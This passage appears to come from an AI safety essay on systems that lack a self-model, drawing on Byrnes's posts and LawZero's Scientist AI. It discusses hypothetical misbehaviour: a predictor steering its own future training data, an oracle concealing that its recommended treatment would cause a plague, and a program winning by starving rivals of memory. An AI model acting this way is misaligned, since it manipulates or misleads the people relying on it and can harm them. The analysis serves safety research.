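Engineers can open a domain without meaning to. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes imagines asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then training it on articles about whatever it names. This is a sensible way to prepare it for more detailed questions, but it also lets the system's answers determine what it reads next. Byrnes worried that if articles about hematite were clear and articles about pyrite were confusing, the system might name hematite because the articles it read next would be easier to predict. A commenter replied that standard training methods don't encourage this. Byrnes agreed that it would be illogical but thought a system relying on rules of thumb might still do it.

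The bundle view is more encouraging, because provers, protein predictors, layout optimisers and many other restricted systems, like Drexler's services, might together cover most of what people need from AI. But the coordinator would need information about what each part can do, so the self-knowledge that designers left out of the parts would return there. If people coordinate the parts, that information is in their heads, manuals and records. Designers who hold this view should therefore pay most attention to the coordinator. They could keep it simple and store its information about the other parts where people can read and correct it.

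Scientist AI already has this structure. Its predictor has no memory, but the code around it can keep a history of earlier answers and use other tools. That code can also call a separate AI agent, and the whole system may then pursue goals even if the predictor doesn't. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as the direction of LawZero's current research.

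Designers who treat narrow successes as partial evidence should look for successes on tasks like the one their system will do. For example, if a system without a self-model successfully ran a single long, failure-prone procedure in a real laboratory, the builders of a laboratory planner would learn much more from that than from another champion chess engine.

### Harm without self-knowledge

A system without a self-model can still do harm. Somebody could use a protein predictor to help design a toxin. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggests that an oracle asked for a future without cancer might describe one in which a plague has killed everyone, or recommend a treatment without mentioning that it would start the plague. Byrnes thought users could avoid this by asking follow-up questions, since the answers might be imperfect but would not be manipulative. That still depends on users asking the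 right questions.

Programs can also affect their surroundings without representing them. One commenter recalled a program that won a contest by taking up so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out. It had no information about the other programs and had repeated what worked. Byrnes considered such accidents much easier to control than harmful plans, which require a system to connect its own processing with the world. Even if he is right, a system that does not know itself can still cause these accidents.

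A system can also be unsafe even if one of its components is safe. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that proving a world model safe would be an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that a general AI containing it was safe. LawZero says its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system.

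A system's ignorance of how its outputs are used can itself cause problems. Byrnes's 2021 post describes a system that predicts share prices while people secretly watch its predictions. They buy shares when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises therefore tend to come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy Byrnes suggests is to tell the system that people are acting on its predictions.
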